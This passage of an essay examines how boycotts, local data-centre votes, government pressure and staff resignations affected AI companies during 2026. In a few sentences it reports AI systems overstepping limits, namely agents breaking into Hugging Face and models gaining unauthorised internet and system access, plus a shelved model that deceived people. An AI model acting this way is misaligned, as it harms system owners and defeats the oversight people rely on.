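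Claude's paying consumers increased by about 75 per cent between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The boycott doesn't account for all of this growth, because AI customers change companies readily anyway. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, summarises a study of American card payments in which only 20 to 45 per cent of customers were still paying the same provider a year later. Switching increased around major model releases. If a company already loses most of its subscribers every year for ordinary reasons, a few more leaving on principle may make little difference to it.

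The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called for a much broader boycott on 9 September 2026, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He argues that the leading laboratories admit to doing something dangerous without a serious plan for managing it, and that government is too close to the industry to intervene. He wants the laboratories to stop building, or at least deploying, "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people can't trust or align with human values. He would lift the boycott once the laboratories had put this right. He fears catastrophes such as AI-designed diseases and attacks on infrastructure, though he doesn't expect AI to exterminate humanity.

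Marcus presents the boycott as a last resort if governments don't act, and he answers the objection that China would carry on by proposing a deal with China. He therefore sees consumer pressure as a substitute for American law but not for an international agreement.

No published figure isolates the effect of his appeal, but any effect on ChatGPT's total use must have been small, since its weekly users rose from just over 1 billion in late August to 1.2 billion in September and October. His boycott also fails Bregman's test. Anyone leaving ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract could switch to Claude within a minute, whereas giving up generative AI altogether means doing tasks such as writing emails without it. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few seem worried enough to stop using it.

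### The votes against data centres

Opposition to AI has been far more effective where people can see what they oppose. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers' totals differ slightly because they count different measures.

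Voters opposed data centres for mostly local reasons. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres (*Midterm rout for data centers* (2026)). Opponents there and elsewhere also objected to air pollution and water use. In Ohio, where voters approved 21 restrictions, concern about electricity bills was equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas (Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)).

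The difficulties of stigmatising individual users don't apply to data centres. Data centres can't be hidden, and their neighbours bear the noise and the bills. Those neighbours can vote against a data centre without giving up their chatbots, which work just as well from one in another state. An August survey cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that 75 per cent of the public opposed data centres in their own communities. A Pew survey reported by Fox 2 Detroit found that 58 per cent of American adults said they disliked politicians who supported building data centres near their homes or communities.

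The measures are more limited than the results suggest. Many apply only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or only for a set period, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

Local bans have hardly slowed construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts more than 300 across the United States, which have delayed three projects totalling 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that developers expect to bring into operation by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic are also looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the usual cap.

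In principle, a shortage of computing power would restrain dangerous capabilities, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted relies on this. That treaty would limit training everywhere, while a town can only send a data centre to another place. The town's objections also have nothing to do with what the computers are for. A developer that paid for its own power station, recycled its water and kept the noise down would satisfy most of the neighbours and could still train any model it liked.

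Local bans could have a larger effect if they spread to most of the suitable sites, or if they led politicians to regulate AI itself. Scarcer sites would make computing more expensive, so developers would have to give up some work, probably starting with the least profitable. There is no reason to think that this would be the most dangerous work.

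## How AI companies and researchers respond to moral pressure

Local voters can block a new data centre, but executives decide what a company trains in the ones it already has. Those executives depend on researchers who are hard to replace. Whether stigma can restrain dangerous AI therefore depends partly on how executives and researchers react when others condemn their work.

### Five ways to respond to stigma

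Sauer and Reveraert describe five responses to stigma. They draw on work by the political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen on how states cope with stigma, and by the communication scholar Rebecca Meisenbach on how individuals do.

| Response | What the target does | A state that did it |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoidance** | Hides the discrediting attribute or keeps away from critics | Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons |
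| **Rejection** | Recognises the stigma but denies that it applies | Austria in 2000, after a far-right party joined its government |
| **Counter-stigmatisation** | Presents the attribute as a source of pride or as serving a higher purpose | Cuba, which took pride in the communism that the United States condemned |
| **Evasion** | Admits the attribute but blames someone else for it | India, which justifies its nuclear weapons by pointing to Pakistan and China |
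| **Acceptance** | Agrees with the critics and changes its conduct | South Africa, which decided to give up its nuclear weapons at the end of the 1980s |

Campaigners get what they want only if their target accepts the moral pressure, and they can end up worse off if the target rejects it. When Austria's Freedom Party entered government, other European countries imposed symbolic sanctions, and Belgium's foreign minister called for a boycott of Austrian skiing. Austrians replied that they had held a free election. The sanctions ended, support for the European Union fell in Austria, and there was hardly any outcry abroad when the party did well again in 2017.

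South Africa's president, F.W. de Klerk, saw nuclear disarmament as part of his country's change from a pariah to an accepted member of the international community. But the end of the Cold War had also reduced its military need for the bomb, so even in this case the desire for acceptance was not the only cause.

AI companies have used all five responses. Avoidance is the hardest to document. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military records on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain. The records showed that the military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Defence contracts are often confidential for ordinary reasons, so the secrecy may have had little to do with shame.

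Anthropic used rejection in September 2026, after a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives. It said it had always been open about the risks and had built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. It didn't dispute that reckless development would be wrong. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has gone further and dismissed the danger itself, calling the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense".

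Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, prefers counter-stigmatisation. In an August essay, he promised shared abundance and said he was surprised that so many AI developers talked of doom. In *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, Wilkins (2026) complains that executives like Zuckerberg treat public anger as a messaging problem.

Evasion may be the most important response in an AI race. Each company can say it would rather go slowly but has to hurry because of China or a less careful rival, much as India and Pakistan each cite the other's bomb. The argument may be sincere, and the example of two developers shows why it can also be correct. But every developer can make it at the same time, so shame won't end the race while they all believe it.

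### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees won the best-known early victory for moral pressure on an AI company. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After Google's part in it became public in 2018, several thousand employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

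Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two senior executives defended the new principles by pointing to a global competition for AI leadership that they said democracies should win. They combined evasion, by blaming competition, with counter-stigmatisation, by presenting the work as a defence of democracy. Five months later, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security tasks, as Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

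Google's departure did not end Maven either. Other contractors continued the work, and the data-analysis company Palantir came to run the main system. By early 2026, Palantir's Maven platform was also the military's main way to use Anthropic's Claude on classified networks, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The protest changed which company did the work and perhaps delayed it a little.

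Google's staff had also lost some of their power by then. In 2018 the company was competing hard for engineers, but in 2023 it cut about 12,000 jobs, and in 2024 it dismissed around 50 people over protests against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Nobody outside Google could enforce the weapons pledge, so its survival depended on how much pressure employees could put on the company.

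### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police murder of George Floyd, three large companies yielded to pressure over facial recognition within days of one another. Researchers had already found that some commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law regulated it.

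Much of this restraint remains. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Congress hasn't passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for, and in 2024 Microsoft also barred US police from using one of its newer AI services for facial recognition. But the promises have had gaps. In 2023 IBM won a contract to build a British government biometrics system that includes face matching, and in 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition.

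These pledges have outlasted Google's, probably because they cost the companies less. Police software was a small business for all three, as cluster bombs were for Textron. Police forces still had the technology because specialists such as Clearview AI kept selling it. Clearview had no popular consumer brand to protect, and the capability that critics condemned was the one its customers wanted.

### Anthropic's refusal

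Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began when the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

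He objected to the two uses for different reasons. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal, because AI can assemble scattered records into a complete picture of anyone's life. He said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable to run them. Anthropic had offered to help improve that reliability. Better technology could therefore remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but not his objection to surveillance, which he presented as wrong in itself.

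Amodei also said that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use emergency powers to force it to drop the safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

Events then moved quickly, and the courts have so far reached opposite results under two different laws.

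| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces the designation; President Trump orders the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws |
| Late March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily halts the designation under one law and the government-wide ban |
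| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic and cancels that designation |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

Lin ruled on three separate grounds that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it notice and a hearing, and exceeded its powers under the law it cited, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The government's technical case rested on the assumption in a four-page memo that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after delivery, a claim the government later dropped. Lin also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage while discussing collaboration on Anthropic's newer Mythos model, as FedScoop's *Trump administration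 attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports.

The majority of the appeals court held that the federal purchasing law it applied doesn't require a supplier to have bad intentions. The possibility that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation was enough. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

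The Pentagon reasonably argues that an army can't rely on a tool whose maker may object to how the army fights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms excluded weapons development and battlefield management, which is much of what defence contractors do (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He described wider limits than the two exceptions Amodei named. But the Pentagon could have addressed this concern by buying from another company. Lin found that officials went further to make a public example of Anthropic.

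The government in effect stigmatised Anthropic for its restraint by making that example of it. Hegseth applied a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and for a time he told every military contractor to stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon easily met Link and Phelan's condition about power, because it controls contracts that many of Anthropic's customers need. A powerful buyer can therefore stigmatise a company that refuses to provide a dangerous capability, although campaigners tend to assume that stigma will fall on the companies that build it.

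The law also discouraged a safeguard in this case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials, including Susan Rice, told the appeals court that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. If the ruling stands, a company deciding whether to copy Anthropic will have to weigh the risk of being excluded from defence work.

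Anthropic could afford those substantial costs. It told the court that the designation had lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Yet consumers had moved to Claude during the boycott of ChatGPT, and on 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, the most any company has raised in a listing (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). A smaller firm that relied on military contracts might not have survived the same refusal.

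### What Anthropic's rivals did

OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic refused. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told staff that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and about 70 employees signed an open letter of solidarity with Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. But the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes". In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI said it would enforce its limits by running the models only in the cloud, never on a drone or other device, and by using its own software to detect forbidden uses.

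Critics attacked the deal all weekend, and on 2 March OpenAI announced changes. GigaLaw's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Agreement to Prohibit Domestic Surveillance* reports that, under the new text, the military would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement, according to Notebookcheck. This is unusually good evidence that moral pressure works, because OpenAI changed a signed contract within days without an order from a court or regulator. However, the word "intentionally" is open to interpretation, and OpenAI kept the contract.

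On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services on its classified networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). Several of these companies have said that nobody will use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's two exceptions have become something like an industry standard, at least in public. Outsiders can't check whether the companies enforce those limits on a classified network, but if they do, Anthropic's refusal achieved more than depriving the Pentagon of one supplier.

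### The staff revolt of autumn 2026

Researchers had left AI companies in protest before. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans, and Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left warning that the world was in peril (Scripps News). Neither resignation noticeably changed company policy.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would behave well.

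In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) notes that important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the researcher who resigned, which was new. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said current models posed no such threat and the company was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

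Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the independent evaluator METR, and published his reasons for leaving three days after Coxon did. David Robinson left OpenAI in early October and argued that AI companies should take as much care as nuclear power plants do, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He concedes that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of releasing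 the next model. He offers them an alternative, his nonprofit LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

Miller wants friends and landlords to shun AI researchers, whereas Bengio says he isn't passing judgement on those who stay. His appeal is closer to Goffman's account of how stigma works, because it relies on standards his readers already share. For example, Coxon's former colleagues already agree that extinction would be bad.

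Staff pressure has had some effect. Top researchers have great leverage because they are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as Curi (2026) explains in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition on the pace of development. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting bills on transparency in Illinois and independent audits in California.

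OpenAI says its policy follows from what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources say executives were also adapting to political hostility and safety incidents, and that companies which expect regulation want to shape it in their favour. The staff may therefore have pushed for a change that was already under way. Brockman's donation is a more convincing case of staff influence, because staff had objected specifically to that political group.

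Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of researchers who have left or turned down jobs on moral grounds. The financial figures show no sign that stigma has left the companies short of money. Anthropic's listing alone raised about 400 times what the two governments promised LawZero. It also made many employees rich, as the interviewer points out to Bengio in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Valuable shares could give researchers a reason to stay, but could also mean they can afford to resign.

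### Why did OpenAI stop some of its work?

OpenAI interrupted its work three times in the same period. On 18 August, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some training. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In late September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

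OpenAI's own tests and incidents best explain the timing. The second pause followed a specific failure, and the company gave a specific reason for shelving the model. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, and few customers want to give such an agent access to their email.

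Legal risk probably mattered too. Florida was already suing OpenAI, and releasing a model that had failed internal safety tests would have given the state's lawyers strong evidence. California didn't sue over the Hugging Face breach until 16 November, so that suit can't have caused the earlier decisions, though OpenAI's lawyers may have expected a similar one.

The effect of reputation is harder to separate from the other causes. Tests can show that a model falls below a standard, but executives choose the standard and decide whether to follow it when a release is due. Public anger and unhappy researchers may have made them stricter. Internal documents from the lawsuits may eventually show whether OpenAI would have released a model with the same results a year earlier. Whatever the reason, the restraint was brief, and OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

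### What pressure can cost

Moral pressure on AI companies may drive out the employees most likely to object to dangerous work. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers fear less conscientious people will replace them if they leave. Suppose 30 of a company's important researchers would oppose a reckless training run, and managers back down if at least 25 object. If ten of the 30 resign and their replacements don't object, only 20 objectors remain and the run goes ahead.

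If the company can't replace the ten researchers who resign, however, it has only 90 left, and the loss may delay the run by more than their objections would have. Resignation is therefore most useful when the person has rare skills that the company needs to make its models more powerful, such as Coxon's in pretraining. A safety researcher's departure may slow the company much less and remove a useful critic, though valuable work elsewhere, which Benton hopes to do at METR, could make up for that.

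Companies facing criticism may also disclose less. Anthropic announced in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and critics have since used such incidents against it. A rival could conclude that it is safer not to disclose them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Whether or not the allegation is true, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they say to outsiders. This avoidance response harms the public most when an early report would have prevented an accident.

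Benton proposes requiring companies to report incidents and near misses, publish adequate safety plans and let independent assessors check them. Companies could then no longer legally avoid embarrassment by staying silent. The law would provide the information that stigma depends on, and could do so without forbidding any capability.

Opponents can organise too. A political group backed by Leading the Future, which Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz help fund, reportedly spent $3.7 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supports AI regulation and was running for Congress. Its advertisements embarrassed even some people in the industry. OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, compared them to self-parody and thought they would make Bores look like a popular champion, according to Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*. Well-funded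 attacks can still deter other politicians with less money or less sympathetic voters.

The most serious danger of moral pressure is violence. AI executives have received threats, and in November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group disowned him and restated its commitment to nonviolence. Campaigners aren't responsible for every unstable person who hears them, but anyone who says that named individuals are about to kill everybody's children should expect a few listeners to treat that as a reason for violence. Threats also help the companies by shifting attention from the dangers of AI to the danger posed by its critics.

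### Whom should campaigners blame?

Supporters of moral pressure accept these drawbacks because they think legislation is too slow. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that criticism has achieved a lot for the modest effort involved. Many employees want to do the right thing, and their employers fear that staff and recruits will see the company as the villain.

His main example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt a model's training, and would have to prove an imminent risk of catastrophe. Each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on advanced AI. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about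 state laws.

Wiblin isn't satisfied, because Anthropic's changes apparently still wouldn't let states halt a dangerous model themselves. He acknowledges that the company has good reason not to trust federal officials with wide powers, given how the Trump administration has treated it. Within weeks, pressure from critics won concessions on a text that Anthropic hadn't published, but it didn't change the company's position on who should be able to stop an AI company.

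Miller's supporters would apply much more pressure than this. He argues that police and soldiers won't enforce a ban on superintelligence against rich and determined developers unless they believe the ban is morally right. He also thinks that most people already worry about AI but don't know they are a majority, and that once they knew this, they could condemn developers without seeming eccentric.

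Some people who share his fears answer that calling someone evil forces onlookers to choose sides, and that they may side against a movement still seeking credibility. Vegetarians can shame meat-eaters in parts of India where most people already avoid meat, but elsewhere shaming often makes vegetarians unpopular. Polls show that most people worry about AI, but people can worry about it without condemning it.

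These critics advise campaigners to blame chief executives and appeal to the staff as potential allies. Executives get less public sympathy and have more control over what a company builds. The British suffragette Constance Lytton similarly described policemen and prison guards as good people and kept her anger for those in charge. But this advice can excuse highly paid researchers who could leave at any time and whose skills the company can't do without.

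The events of 2026 still mostly favour it. Employees signed the petition, opposed the political donation and publicly supported Coxon. Some of his supporters were still working on the models he had warned about. Miller would condemn these people along with their employers. If campaigners had already taught them to expect only contempt from outsiders, they would have had less reason to speak.
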